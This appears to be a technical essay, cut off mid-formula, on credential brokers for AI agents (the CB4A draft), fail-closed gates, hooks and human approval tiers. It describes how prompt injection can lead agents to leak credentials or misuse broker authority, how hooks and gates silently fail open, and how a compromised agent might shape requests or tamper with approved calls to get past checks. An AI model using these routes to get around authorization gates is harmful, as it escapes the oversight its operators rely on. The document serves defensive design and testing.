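# Fail-closed design and audit logging in credential brokers for AI agents

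## How a credential broker gives an agent access to tools

A credential broker is a service that sits between an AI agent and the outside systems the agent uses. It holds the keys and tokens those systems require and lets the agent use them under a set of rules, without giving it the long-lived secrets themselves. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) is probably the most detailed public design for one. It is a proposal by one person, Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and is not a standard. Several companies have released their own brokers, most of which work differently from the design Hartman prefers.

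### Agents, tool calls and delegated access

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools on a person's behalf. The model reads the task and proposes a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back as text to the model, which then proposes the next step. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information (a web search, reading a file), from execution tools, which change something (sending an email, running a command).

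An agent's model produces only text, so it can't post a message or edit a database record by itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the program around the model carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

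Most of the services behind these tools require a credential, which is proof that the caller may use the service. It may be an API key, a long random string that a program sends with each request, or an access token, which does the same job and usually expires. Many API keys work for anyone who presents them until somebody cancels them.

When a person gives an agent a task, the agent acts with authority borrowed from that person. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the requester may do what it asks. A valid key helps with authentication at most. For example, an agent may hold a key to a company's whole workspace on Slack, the workplace chat service, when its user asked for only one message in one channel. The key doesn't record the limits of that request.

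### What goes wrong when the agent holds the keys

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it doesn't reliably tell them apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent later retrieves, and the agent may follow them. The attacker needs no direct access to the agent. Kim and colleagues cite real cases in which attackers used prompt injection to reach private GitHub repositories.

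Prompt injection is much more dangerous when the agent can reach its credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service in which code written by Claude, Anthropic's model, ran in the same container as the credentials. An injected instruction only had to get Claude to read the credentials from its own environment. An attacker who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

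Ordinary software has a version of this problem, but a conventional program calls a fixed list of services, so its operator can give it exactly the keys it needs. Hartman points out that an agent chooses which services to call as it works. It might need to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next, often with no person present, so the easiest option is to give it every key it could need. One successful injection then lets an attacker use all of them, and they keep working after the task ends.

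Hartman's main example of the risk of storing many keys in one place is the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM is a gateway through which companies send requests to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it typically holds keys for many providers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on 24 March on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Their code searched the machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what it found to a domain that did not belong to LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. In a written version of a town hall with its users, LiteLLM (2026) added that PyPI and its own team had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. Customers who ran the official Docker image were not affected, because that image did not rely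 on the compromised packages.

Hartman gives much bigger numbers, with more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and roughly 500,000 corporate identities stolen. LiteLLM's *Security Update* confirms how the theft worked but contains neither figure. Hartman attributes these figures to the wider campaign, which he calls TeamPCP. LiteLLM also suspects a link to a broader compromise of Trivy, a security scanner it used in its build process. The figures are best read as an unconfirmed estimate for the whole campaign, not as a measure of what LiteLLM's users lost.

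The incident is an imperfect argument for brokers, because a gateway that holds dozens of keys is a lot like a broker. Hartman acknowledges this, calling the part of his broker that handles keys the highest-value target in the architecture.

A broker also leaves part of the injection problem unsolved. An agent that cannot read the Slack key can still use its valid identity to ask the broker to post an attacker's message. Security researchers call an intermediary a confused deputy when it acts with authority that the real originator of the request never had. If the broker attaches credentials to every request, the attacker cannot steal the key but can still get the message posted. Checking each request therefore matters at least as much as hiding the key, and most of the mechanisms in CB4A support these checks.

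### One request through CB4A

Hartman's example is an agent that posts a weekly standup summary (a short report on what a team is doing) to the #engineering channel on Slack.

The agent needs an identity before it can request anything. SPIRE, an existing system that issues identities to running software, checks the machine and the agent's process, then issues a credential that names the user and the session. The credential lasts an hour by default. The agent can't renew it and has to pass the checks again to get another.

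The agent then fills in what Hartman calls a Task Request Envelope. For the standup post, the envelope names the service, the action (posting a message), the channel, the requested permission (`channels:write`) and a lifetime of 60 seconds. It also includes a reference to the user's original instruction and a one-line explanation, "Post weekly standup summary". The agent signs the envelope with its identity and submits it over an encrypted connection where both sides prove who they are.

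The envelope goes to the policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow a request. It verifies the agent's identity, compares the service, action and permission with the administrator's rules, and checks whether the request fits the agent's past behaviour. Hartman forbids it to consider the agent's explanation. This seems right, because an agent under an attacker's influence can write whatever explanation is most likely to win approval. The explanation is included so that investigators can read it after an incident.

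The policy decision point also assigns the request to an approval tier, which determines whether a person must approve it first. A routine post would presumably fall in the lowest tier, which requires no human approval. Hartman specifies an answer in under 10 milliseconds for that tier. If the policy decision point is down, the broker fails closed by issuing no token.

Once the request is approved, the policy decision point signs a decision specifying the exact permission and lifetime and sends it to the credential delivery point, the component that issues or uses credentials. The credential delivery point accepts only these signed decisions. It fetches the long-lived Slack credential from a vault (a protected store for secrets), uses it to obtain a new token that works for 60 seconds, erases the original from memory, and passes the new token to the agent. It can also use DPoP, an existing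 internet specification, to tie the token to a pair of cryptographic keys that the agent has just generated. The agent then signs each call with the private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

The agent posts its summary. The token expires after 60 seconds, whether or not the agent has finished, and the agent must request a new one to post again. The broker records the whole sequence in an append-only log.

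The envelope in the example names #engineering, but the permission it requests is `channels:write`, and the service that accepts a token determines how narrow its scope can be. If Slack can't restrict a token to one channel, the agent will hold a token that works in other channels too for a minute, regardless of what the policy decision point approved. Slack isn't on Hartman's list of ways to make short-lived tokens, which covers Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, GitHub, and services that support a general token-exchange standard. For a service with no such mechanism, his design uses a proxy instead. If Slack has none, the broker would post the standup summary itself, and the agent would never hold a Slack token.

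### Why the component that decides holds no keys

Hartman requires that the policy decision point never handle credential material and that the credential delivery point never make policy decisions. The policy decision point has to parse whatever the agent sends, so an attacker could try to exploit it with a crafted value in one of the fields. If the attack succeeds, the attacker controls a component that holds no credential material.

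How much this protects depends on which component is compromised. An attacker who controls the policy decision point could presumably sign approvals that the credential delivery point would honour. The attacker would then get short-lived tokens, which can do plenty of harm, but the long-lived credentials would stay in the vault. Compromising the credential delivery point is worse, because the attacker can read long-lived credentials as they pass through memory and does not need an approval. Of the eleven threats Hartman lists, this is the only one he rates critical. He proposes removing the component's shell access, restricting its network connections and having it wipe each credential immediately after use. He concedes that a brief exposure cannot be eliminated, because the component must hold the real key in memory to make a token from it.

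### Three ways to lend a credential

The standup request followed the route Hartman recommends, one of three he defines. The routes differ in what the agent ends up holding and who can watch it work.

| Model | What the agent holds | Who sees each call to the service | What a thief gains from the agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the broker makes the call | A session token for the broker | The broker and the service | No credential for the service itself |
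| B: the broker issues a short-lived token | A real but temporary token | The service | Use of the token until it expires, unless DPoP blocks it |
| C: the broker hands over the real key | The long-lived key | The service | The key, until revocation succeeds |

Under Model A, the agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the real credential and forwards the request. The reply comes back the same way. agentgateway (2026), a gateway project that took CB4A as its starting point, calls this much easier to describe than to build. The broker can inspect, log or block every call, and the destination service needs no special features. But each call makes two network hops, the proxy has to understand the format of every service behind it, and if the proxy stops, so does everything that depends on it.

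In Model B, the broker issues a token and the agent then calls the service directly. This is faster and removes the broker as a bottleneck, and the large cloud providers have run this kind of arrangement at scale for years. However, the broker can't observe how the agent uses the token. It can record that it issued a token for posting to Slack, but only Slack can record what the agent posted and how many times. Hartman's log format includes an entry for the use of a credential, but he doesn't explain how the broker would be able to write one under Model B. His closest suggestion is to monitor the services' own logs.

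In Model C, which barely counts as brokering, the broker gives the agent the actual long-lived key and schedules its revocation for when the task ends or the time runs out. If the revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely. Hartman calls this the weakest model and reserves it for old services with no alternative.

It's unclear which services those would be, since Model A works with any of them. The answer may depend on what a small operator has installed. Hartman's minimum deployment includes only Model B, and the proxy comes with a more advanced tier of features. An operator running the minimum deployment who needs a service without short-lived tokens has to add the proxy, resort to Model C or go without the service.

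### Brokers in use

Credential brokers for agents are already on the market, and most of those described here resemble Model A, which Hartman treats as the fallback.

Anthropic's engineers fixed the problem with their container by moving the credentials out of it. For tools that connect through MCP, the tokens are now stored in a vault. Claude calls a proxy with a token that identifies the session, and the proxy fetches the matching credential and calls the outside service. The program that runs the agent's loop never receives the credentials either. The engineers saw narrower tokens as an obvious mitigation but an unreliable one, because narrow scoping assumes limits on what Claude can do with restricted access, and Claude keeps getting more capable. That is a fair objection to relying on Model B, although a 60-second token lifetime weakens it somewhat.

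Infisical (2026), a company that sells software for managing secrets, released Agent Vault on 22 April 2026 as an open-source research preview. It intercepts the agent's encrypted web traffic, attaches the credential and sends the request on, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. In Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, Tony Dang announced a commercial successor that retrieves secrets from Infisical's main product as needed instead of storing them. The operator lists the hosts the proxy should cover and the secret for each, sets up separate identities for the agent and the proxy, and routes outbound traffic through the proxy, which preferably runs on a different machine from the agent. Dang reports tens of thousands of installations of Agent Vault, by the company's own count. Infisical now uses the name Agent Vault for a broader product that controls agents' access, which its *Agent Vault*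 page still labels a preview.

Kong, which makes software for managing APIs, has a similar product in general release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access* that the agent logs in under its own identity, a service called Kong Identity determines what it may reach, and Token Vault supplies the credential when the agent makes an authorised request. This is broadly the same as Hartman's division between deciding on access and delivering the credential.

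The exception is Vercel, a hosting company. In *The end of credential sprawl for agents*, Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026) describe Vercel Connect, which is close to Model B and has been in general release since August 2026. A developer's code requests a short-lived token at run time, with permissions for the task at hand. They argue that a vault makes a long-lived token harder to steal but no less dangerous once stolen. Vercel Connect's tokens refresh automatically, whereas Hartman's expire for good and the agent has to start again. Vercel Connect supports Slack, so the standup example could perhaps run on Model B after all.

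The companies that built the products wrote all of these sources except the news report on Kong. The sources are good evidence that brokers exist and of roughly how they work, but much weaker evidence of how well they resist attacks.

### The standing of the draft

CB4A is an individual Internet-Draft, version 00, dated 29 March 2026. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, and publication as a draft does not imply endorsement. Hartman marked CB4A as informational, and its official record listed no IETF stream that had adopted it. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, and this one was due to expire on 30 September 2026. There seems to be no version 01. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual draft from July, covers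 related ground but is a separate proposal.

The text has the inconsistencies and gaps of a first version. The abstract mentions ten threats, but the appendix lists eleven. More seriously, Hartman requires DPoP in his security considerations but omits it from the minimum deployment, which he still calls a complete system. An operator who built only that minimum would give agents tokens that anyone could copy and use until they expired. He reports no implementation or measurements, so figures such as the 10-millisecond approval are design targets.

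## What it means for a gate to fail closed

A gate is any check that a tool call must pass before it takes effect. It fails closed if it refuses the call whenever it can't establish a valid permission. It fails open if the call goes ahead when the check breaks or returns no result.

A permission is valid only if it is positive, authentic and current. Positive means the gate has received an explicit approval, since the absence of a refusal isn't enough. Authentic means the approval came from the component with authority to give it, which a gate can usually confirm by checking a cryptographic signature. Current means the approval hasn't expired or been withdrawn. The approval must also cover the call being made, since permission to post in #engineering doesn't include permission to delete the channel.

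A gate that fails closed allows a call *c* to run at time *t* if and only if it holds a reply that names *c*, has the decision "approved", carries a valid signature and expires after *t*. It refuses in every other case, including a denial, an error, a timeout, a reply in the wrong format and a value it doesn't recognise.

### Two gates that differ only when something breaks

Both functions below send a tool call to a checker, the service or script that decides whether to allow the call, and wait up to two seconds for a reply. The first function fails closed.

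```
function closed_gate(call):
    permitted = false
    try:
        reply = ask_checker(call, timeout = 2 seconds)
        permitted = signature_is_valid(reply)
                    and reply.call_id == call.id
                    and now() < reply.expiry
                    and reply.decision == "approved"
    on any error:
        permitted = false
    if permitted:
        run(call)
    else:
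        refuse(call)
```

The second fails open.

```
function open_gate(call):
    try:
        reply = ask_checker(call, timeout = 2 seconds)
        if reply.decision == "denied":
            refuse(call)
            return
    on any error:
        write_to_log(error)
    run(call)
```

| What the checker returns | `closed_gate` | `open_gate` |
|---|---|---|
| A valid approval | Runs the call | Runs the call |
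| "denied" | Refuses | Refuses |
| "escalated" | Refuses | Runs the call |
| Nothing within two seconds | Refuses | Runs the call |
| A web server's error page | Refuses | Runs the call |
| An approval that expired yesterday | Refuses | Runs the call |
| An approval with a forged signature | Refuses | Runs the call |

The two functions behave identically as long as the checker is up and returns yes or no, which are the cases a developer is most likely to test. They differ in every other case. `closed_gate` runs the call only if a variable that starts out false has changed, and only a complete and correct approval changes it. `open_gate` runs the call on its last line, and anything that goes wrong falls through to that line. It's easy to write `open_gate` by accident, because catching an error, logging it and carrying on is good practice in much of a program.

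The policy decision point in Hartman's CB4A can return "approved", "denied" or "escalated", and the last presumably means that a person still has to decide. A credential delivery point that refused only on "denied" would issue a token for a request still waiting for approval.

### Default deny, fail-safe and partial service

Default deny is a policy rule that refuses whatever no other rule permits. It applies while the gate is working, whereas failing closed means refusing requests when the gate isn't working. A gate can have either one without the other, though people confuse them because both end in a refusal.

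*Agent tool governance*, GitLab's documentation for a beta feature of its software development platform, describes a gate that fails closed on errors but does not deny by default. An administrator sets each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask (the user must approve each use) or Always Deny. When an agent requests a tool, the governance layer checks for a rule for the project, then for the group of projects, then in a table of defaults, which allows reading and requires approval for writing and deleting. If the governance service hits a persistent error, the agent gets no tools. But if no rule exists at any level, the tool defaults to Always Allow.

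The table of defaults should already catch anything that writes or deletes, so it is unclear which tools reach that last fallback. They are probably the tools nobody has classified. If so, when an administrator adds a destructive tool and forgets to classify it, agents can use it without a prompt even while the governance service is working normally. GitLab also doesn't specify how long an error must last before it counts as persistent, or what an agent may do in the meantime.

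The opposite combination is also possible. A team could write a script that permits a short list of commands and refuses everything else, which is default deny in its strictest form, and then run it inside a program that continues if the script crashes.

The older term "fail-safe defaults" covers some of both ideas. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it a design principle for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a system should start from no access and list the conditions for granting it, rather than start from access and list exclusions. This is safer because a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out somebody who should have got in, and who will complain, while a mistake in one that excludes people tends to let somebody in, possibly without anyone noticing. The principle is closest to default deny, but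 the argument applies equally well to a broken gate, and the variable that starts out false in `closed_gate` is a direct application of it.

The term "fail-safe" can be confusing here because in engineering it describes whichever state does the least harm, open or closed. An electrically locked fire door unlocks when the power fails so that people inside can get out, while a bank vault stays shut. Both are fail-safe, but only the vault fails closed. For tool calls, refusal is usually the safe state because it leaves things as they were, but it can do harm partway through a task. For example, if an agent moving a website deletes the old address record and the gate then fails closed, the agent can't add the new record and the site goes down.

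A gate can also offer partial service by handling only the requests whose permission it can still establish without the broken part. It still fails closed if every request it lets through meets the full requirements for permission. It fails open if the system lowers those requirements because something is broken, for example by waiving human approval when the approval service is down.

### CB4A's six failures

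Hartman writes that CB4A must never default to failing open, and he sets out what the broker should do in six outages. The last column of this table is an addition that follows from the rest of his design.

| What is unavailable | Hartman's rule | What agents can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy decision point | Fail closed | Use tokens they already hold |
| Credential delivery point | Fail closed | Use tokens they already hold |
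| Vault | Fail closed | Use tokens they already hold |
| Audit trail | Fail closed | Use tokens they already hold |
| Approval service | Low-risk requests continue, all others fail | Get new tokens for low-risk requests |
| SPIRE (the identity system) | No new sessions, but existing identities stay valid | Get new tokens under an existing identity |

If the vault or the credential delivery point is down, the broker needs no code to refuse a new request, because either the key for making the agent's token or the component that makes it is missing. This is an advantage of using a credential broker as a gate, since no response to a new request has the same effect as a refusal. In the other two fail-closed outages, when the policy decision point or the audit trail is down, the credential delivery point can still make a token, so the broker fails closed only if someone has written a check to stop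 it and that check works.

The approval service is the first apparent exception to Hartman's claim. When it's down, the broker keeps approving low-risk requests and denies those that need a person's approval. This seems to be a sound way to provide partial service, since low-risk requests never needed the approval service and the policy decision point still checks them as usual. But it depends on sorting requests correctly by risk. Hartman's list of threats includes a compromised agent that shapes its requests to qualify for automatic approval, which is the only way to get a request approved during an outage.

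The rule for SPIRE is harder to judge. An identity that SPIRE has already issued lasts an hour by default, and during an outage the policy decision point can presumably keep verifying its signature with keys it already has. The identity alone authorises nothing, because each request still needs a decision. But SPIRE checks a process only when it issues an identity, so that check may be nearly an hour old, and the identity still verifies if an attacker has taken over the agent's process since then. The same is true when SPIRE is running, so an outage doesn't increase this risk during that hour.

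Hartman's draft says in two places that an agent must "re-attest" before it gets another token, but it uses the word loosely, and how long agents can keep working during an outage depends on its meaning. If re-attesting means going back to SPIRE, an outage stops every agent within about a minute, as the 60-second tokens expire, even though the agents' identities are still valid. If it means sending a new request under the identity the agent already has, agents can keep getting tokens for up to an hour and use the last one for a minute after that. The draft's rule for the outage only makes sense under the second meaning.

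Neither case is failing open by the definition above, because the broker still has a positive and authentic permission for each token it issues, as current as the lifetimes allow.

A bigger weakness is that the list covers only outages. Hartman says he specifies the behaviour for every failure mode, yet he has no rule for a component that is running but gives wrong answers. For instance, the policy decision point loads its rules from a policy store. If it can't reach the store and keeps using its last copy, it may approve something the administrator banned ten minutes earlier, and the approval will still carry a valid signature. The draft sets no limit on how old the rules may be.

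Another gap arises when the record of an agent's past behaviour is unavailable. A request qualifies for automatic approval only if it fits that record, so a strict implementation would stop approving requests automatically. An implementer could easily skip the comparison and continue approving them instead. Hartman's minimum deployment uses fixed rules with no behavioural record, so the code for skipping the comparison will probably already exist.

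### Tokens that outlive the broker

The rules for outages don't affect tokens that agents already have. Suppose the broker issues a 60-second token and stops a moment later. Under the model Hartman recommends, the agent calls the service directly, so it can continue until the token expires. At five calls a second, it can make up to 60 × 5 = 300 calls after the broker stops.

If *n* agents each hold one fresh token with a lifetime of *T* seconds and make *r* calls a second, they can make at most *n* × *r* × *T* calls after the broker fails. With 60-second tokens and five calls a second, twenty agents could make 6,000 calls. If the broker failed at a random moment, the tokens would be about halfway through their lifetimes on average, which would halve the expected number. These figures assume that the service can issue tokens with such short lifetimes. If its shortest token lasted an hour,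 a single agent could make 18,000 calls.

All 300 calls have permission, because the broker approved a minute of posting rather than a single post, but the standup agent only needed to post once. A broker that hands out tokens is a gate on issuing credentials, and it fails closed at that step. It is a gate on individual calls only to the extent that the token's lifetime is short. DPoP doesn't reduce the number of calls, because it guards only against token theft, but the service's own rate limit might.

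Revocation is of limited help. In Hartman's design, the credential delivery point can revoke tokens as soon as something looks wrong, but not if it has itself failed. Hartman also concedes that services store earlier authorisation decisions and may accept a token for a while after it is revoked. Expiry is more reliable because the service enforces it alone, using a time fixed when the token was made.

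The other two ways to lend a credential differ in what happens when the broker stops. If the broker makes each call itself, the calls stop too. If it hands over the real key and then stops before the scheduled revocation, it presumably never revokes the key, which keeps working until somebody notices. This second case is failing open, which contradicts Hartman's rule that CB4A must never default to fail-open.

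### Hooks that let the call through

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports hooks, which are scripts or other handlers that run automatically at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. A team might use one to block any command that deletes files. A script signals its result partly through its exit code, the number every program returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure.

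In Claude Code, a script run before a tool call can block the call by exiting with code 2, according to Anthropic's reference page for hooks. If the script exits with code 1, the usual code for failure, and prints no valid decision, the call goes ahead. The call also goes ahead by default if the script prints invalid data, times out or doesn't exist. A typo in the script's path therefore disables the check, and the only sign is an error notice in the session.

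The call still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission checks, so a broken hook doesn't authorise anything by itself. But those checks offer little protection if the user has already allowed the command in general and was relying on the hook to catch dangerous cases. Anthropic warns against relying on a stalled hook to block a call and recommends the permission system for hard rules.

Failing open is a defensible default for hooks in general. Many of them do things like check code style or upload usage figures, and few people would want a crashed style checker to stop all work. But it is a bad default for the few hooks that enforce a security policy, and Claude Code can't identify those hooks unless somebody marks them.

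There is now a way to do that. Since version 2.1.295, setting `onFailure` to `"block"` on a hook makes a failure block the call. It covers a script that can't start, any exit code other than 0 or 2, a timeout, invalid output and, for hooks that call a web address, a failed connection or an error status. It doesn't cover everything:

- The setting exists for scripts and web addresses. A hook that relies on a tool from an MCP server still lets the call continue if the server isn't connected.
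- It has no effect on scripts that run in the background.
- Plain text doesn't count as invalid output. A script that prints the word "denied" and exits with code 0 has neither blocked the call nor failed.

The last of these shows how a hook differs from the definition at the start of this section. A hook can veto a call, but the call doesn't need its approval. If the hook runs normally and reports no decision, the permission checks determine whether the call proceeds. Setting `onFailure` makes the hook fail closed in most of the ways it can break, but the hook still doesn't grant permission.

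Small details can also determine whether a gate blocks a call. In Anthropic's example, a script runs a policy check and then uploads some figures. Unless the script is written to pass on the check's exit code, it returns the code of its last line, which is 0, and the refusal is lost. On Windows, a failing script can block the call even without the new setting if Git Bash, a command-line program that comes with Git for Windows, is missing. Once somebody installs it, the same failure lets the call through, so a developer could stop a guard from failing closed by installing an unrelated tool.

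Users of Cursor, another coding agent with hooks, have reported similar problems on its forum. According to *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly*, a hook that prints a denial and exits very quickly can lose its output when the agent makes many calls at once. Cursor then records a successful exit with an empty or partial reply and runs the denied command. An incomplete reply has the same effect in `open_gate`.

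The other report, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, concerns a version from August 2026 on Windows. The user had set `failClosed` to true on three hooks meant to keep the agent out of a directory, but the agent read the files anyway because none of the hooks ran. When the user ran the same script by hand with a realistic request, it returned a denial. Both reports are individual users' accounts and so are weak evidence of how common either fault is. The second does show that a setting for what to do when a hook fails has no effect if the program never starts the hook.

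### One research gate that opens on error and one that shuts

Researchers have deliberately built gates of both kinds. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests gates on a simulated airline booking desk from the benchmark τ²-bench. The simulated tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, 78 per cent of the observed failures left the database wrong without any error message.

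Reddy and colleagues' gates are short pieces of ordinary code that read the proposed call and the database, then allow or reject the call. With four gates in place, the model's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 trials in each condition. If a gate raises an error, the program records it and lets the original call through. They chose this so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block legitimate calls.

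Failing open is reasonable for a benchmark, where no real passenger loses a booking and the tool would have run the call anyway without the gates. But it weakens another of their claims, that a gate guarantees in every run that the forbidden change won't happen. The guarantee holds only if the gate finishes. If an odd value in a booking record crashed the cancellation gate, the cancellation would go through.

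Failing open also doesn't seem to address most of the false blocks that Reddy and colleagues measured. They compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. The baggage gate made the other 40 while running normally with the wrong rule, which wouldn't trigger an error handler. They don't report how often a gate raised an error, so it's hard to say what they gained by failing open.

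*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) makes the opposite choice. It checks what a user types for passwords, personal data and confidential business information before the text reaches a coding agent. It therefore gates prompts rather than tool calls, but the logic is the same. A language model reads the prompt alongside a written policy and returns allow, block or review. PolicyGuard blocks the prompt if the model takes longer than ten seconds, the connection fails, or the reply isn't in the required format or contains an unknown decision. Park and colleagues reason that it's better to inconvenience a developer with a false alarm than to leak a secret, which can't be recalled.

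PolicyGuard's results suggest that the rule about format is harder to apply than it looks. In the final test, the model's replies to 93 of 927 prompts (10%) weren't valid JSON, the structured format the design requires. PolicyGuard used a fallback method to extract a decision from the malformed text instead of blocking those prompts. Whether the gate fails closed for them depends on the fallback. A careless one that searched for the word "allow" could approve a prompt after finding the word in a sentence explaining why the prompt was not allowed.

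PolicyGuard wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless prompts in the test, or 3 per cent. If the malformed replies were spread evenly, about 56 of them concerned harmless prompts, and blocking those too would have raised the rate to around 13 per cent. A gate that relies on a language model will probably produce malformed replies fairly often, so its designers will be tempted to repair them. It would be safer to accept a salvaged "block" but never a salvaged "allow", or to ask the model again.

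PolicyGuard also let through 13 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped. Failing closed does not prevent these errors, because the checker was working but returned the wrong answer.

### Breaking the checker on purpose

The two kinds of gate behave alike in normal use, so the only way to find out which one a system has is to break the checker and see whether the gate still lets requests through. To test Claude Code's `onFailure` setting quickly, Anthropic suggests configuring a hook that points to a script that doesn't exist and then asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`, which lists files. Claude Code blocks the command if the setting is on and runs it if the setting is off.

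A fuller test replaces the checker with a fake that returns prepared faults. The table of replies near the start of this section is a reasonable first list. A tester could add a checker that crashes halfway through its reply and one that replies just after the timeout. The tester should also first confirm that an ordinary approved call succeeds, because a tool that is broken for some other reason looks the same as a gate that refuses.

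Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, applies this approach to the whole program around an agent's model, or harness. He replaces the model provider with a script that stalls, cuts off its reply or refuses, and he kills processes at chosen points during a task. Most of his evidence comes from one program, which he built himself and assessed without a second rater, so the paper is more useful as a list of tests to try than as evidence of how common the faults are.

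His harness reported a command with a three-second limit as timed out, but the command kept running and finished its work. The same thing happened in all three attempts to stop a task by hand. A tester who read only the on-screen message would have recorded a refusal. The test therefore has to check the destination, for example by looking in the Slack channel for the post.

Joshi also tests combinations, because most systems have several gates and their decisions can conflict. His proposed test tries every kind of rule with every permission mode, every result a hook can return, and both a flagged and an unflagged command. The strongest refusal must take precedence in every combination. He lists several ways this can fail, including a hook's approval that overrides a rule forbidding the call, an old "always allow" that overrides a newer prohibition, and a model that writes "already approved"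 in the description of its own request. In another case, the user stops a task while an approval request is still on the screen, and a late click on Allow runs the step even though that permission, while positive and authentic, is no longer current.

This test requires refusals to be decided first, and he found that his own harness doesn't always do this. He also recommends repeating the tests that involve a slow hook or an open approval request thirty times, to catch faults that depend on timing. The fault reported in Cursor appeared only in some runs, and only when the agent made many calls at once, so a single test with one call could easily have missed it.

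## When approval comes from a person or a reviewing model

A software checker normally replies in milliseconds, so a gate can treat two seconds of silence as a fault. A person may not reply because they are asleep or in a meeting, which is not a fault. The gate must still treat silence as a refusal, because it has no valid permission. Otherwise, a compromised agent could get its requests approved by sending them while the reviewer is asleep.

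### CB4A's approval tiers

Hartman sorts requests into three tiers by risk.

| Tier | Requests | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorised in advance and in line with the agent's past behaviour | The policy decision point, automatically |
| 2 | Moderate-risk, or outside the agent's usual behaviour | A person, after a notification on their device |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person who also completes a hardware-backed login |

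In Tier 2, the approver sees the agent's identity, the action, the requested permission and the agent's explanation. If nobody answers within five minutes, the broker denies the request, though an administrator can change that default.

Tier 3 requires FIDO2/WebAuthn, a login standard in which a device such as a security key signs a challenge from the genuine site. Codes from text messages or authenticator apps don't qualify, presumably because a fake login page can capture them. The login makes it hard to impersonate the approver, but it doesn't show that the approver read the request.

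The Tier 2 notification has a weak point: it shows the agent's explanation to the person who decides. A busy manager may well find "Post weekly standup summary" reassuring. Hartman concludes that the explanation poses no risk if implementers follow the draft, because the policy decision point must ignore it, but this reasoning overlooks its effect on the human approver. An implementer could leave the explanation out of the notification, or at least label it as the agent's own claim.

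In a company, the broker must send each approval request to the agent's owner or the responsible team rather than a shared queue, because they know what the agent is for. For example, a sales-report agent's requests go to the head of sales engineering. Requests that involve billing may go to the finance team, and whoever is on call handles requests after hours. If the first person doesn't answer, the request passes to a manager or a backup.

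Hartman doesn't explain how this fits with denying requests after five minutes. Most likely, each person gets a period to answer, and the broker denies the request when the last person's period runs out. Each extra person is also less likely to know the agent. An on-call engineer who receives an unfamiliar request at night has little information to judge it by and should probably deny it.

Hartman's minimum deployment has no human approval. The broker should presumably deny requests above Tier 1, as it does when the approval service is down.

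### Paused and unattended runs

A gate can also hold a tool call until it is approved or rejected. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with its software, describes a run that pauses when a tool needs approval. The developer's program receives a list of pending calls and a saved copy of the run's state, approves or rejects each call, and then resumes the run, perhaps much later.

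A call can't take effect while it waits for approval, so the gate fails closed even though nobody has refused anything. But the request stays open, and somebody may approve it after circumstances have changed. For example, a reviewer might approve cancelling an order after the customer has phoned to keep it. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable, which seems like good advice for any agent that can do damage.

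OpenAI's sample code approves every pending call in a loop without asking anyone. The code is meant to demonstrate the commands, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have an approval step that never blocks a call.

An unattended run may have nobody available to approve a call. Developers can start Claude Code unattended with the command `claude -p` or through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a programming library. According to Anthropic's documentation, since version 2.1.302 these runs start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval. The developer can approve a command in advance with a rule, or connect a hook or another program that answers in a person's place. A separate mode, `dontAsk`, denies almost every call that would otherwise produce a prompt.

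Before that version, some unattended runs could start in auto mode, in which a model reviews the calls, if Claude Code didn't download its feature flags (switches that Anthropic sets remotely). Turning off telemetry could prevent the download, so a privacy setting could change who reviewed an agent's actions.

### Tying an approval to one action

Suppose an agent asks to delete old records from a test table, and its owner approves this call:

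```
delete_records(table = "customers_test", before = "2024-01-01")
```

Suppose a reviewer approves request 17, which deletes records in `customers_test`. Before the call runs, an agent under an attacker's influence or a faulty hook might change the target to `customers`. If the gate has recorded only that request 17 is approved, it will let the call delete real customers' records. The `closed_gate` function shown earlier could make this mistake because it compares the call's identifier with the reply but never compares the arguments.

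The approver can prevent this by signing a hash of the whole request. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. The approver's device signs

*h* = H(action, arguments, requester, expiry, *n*)

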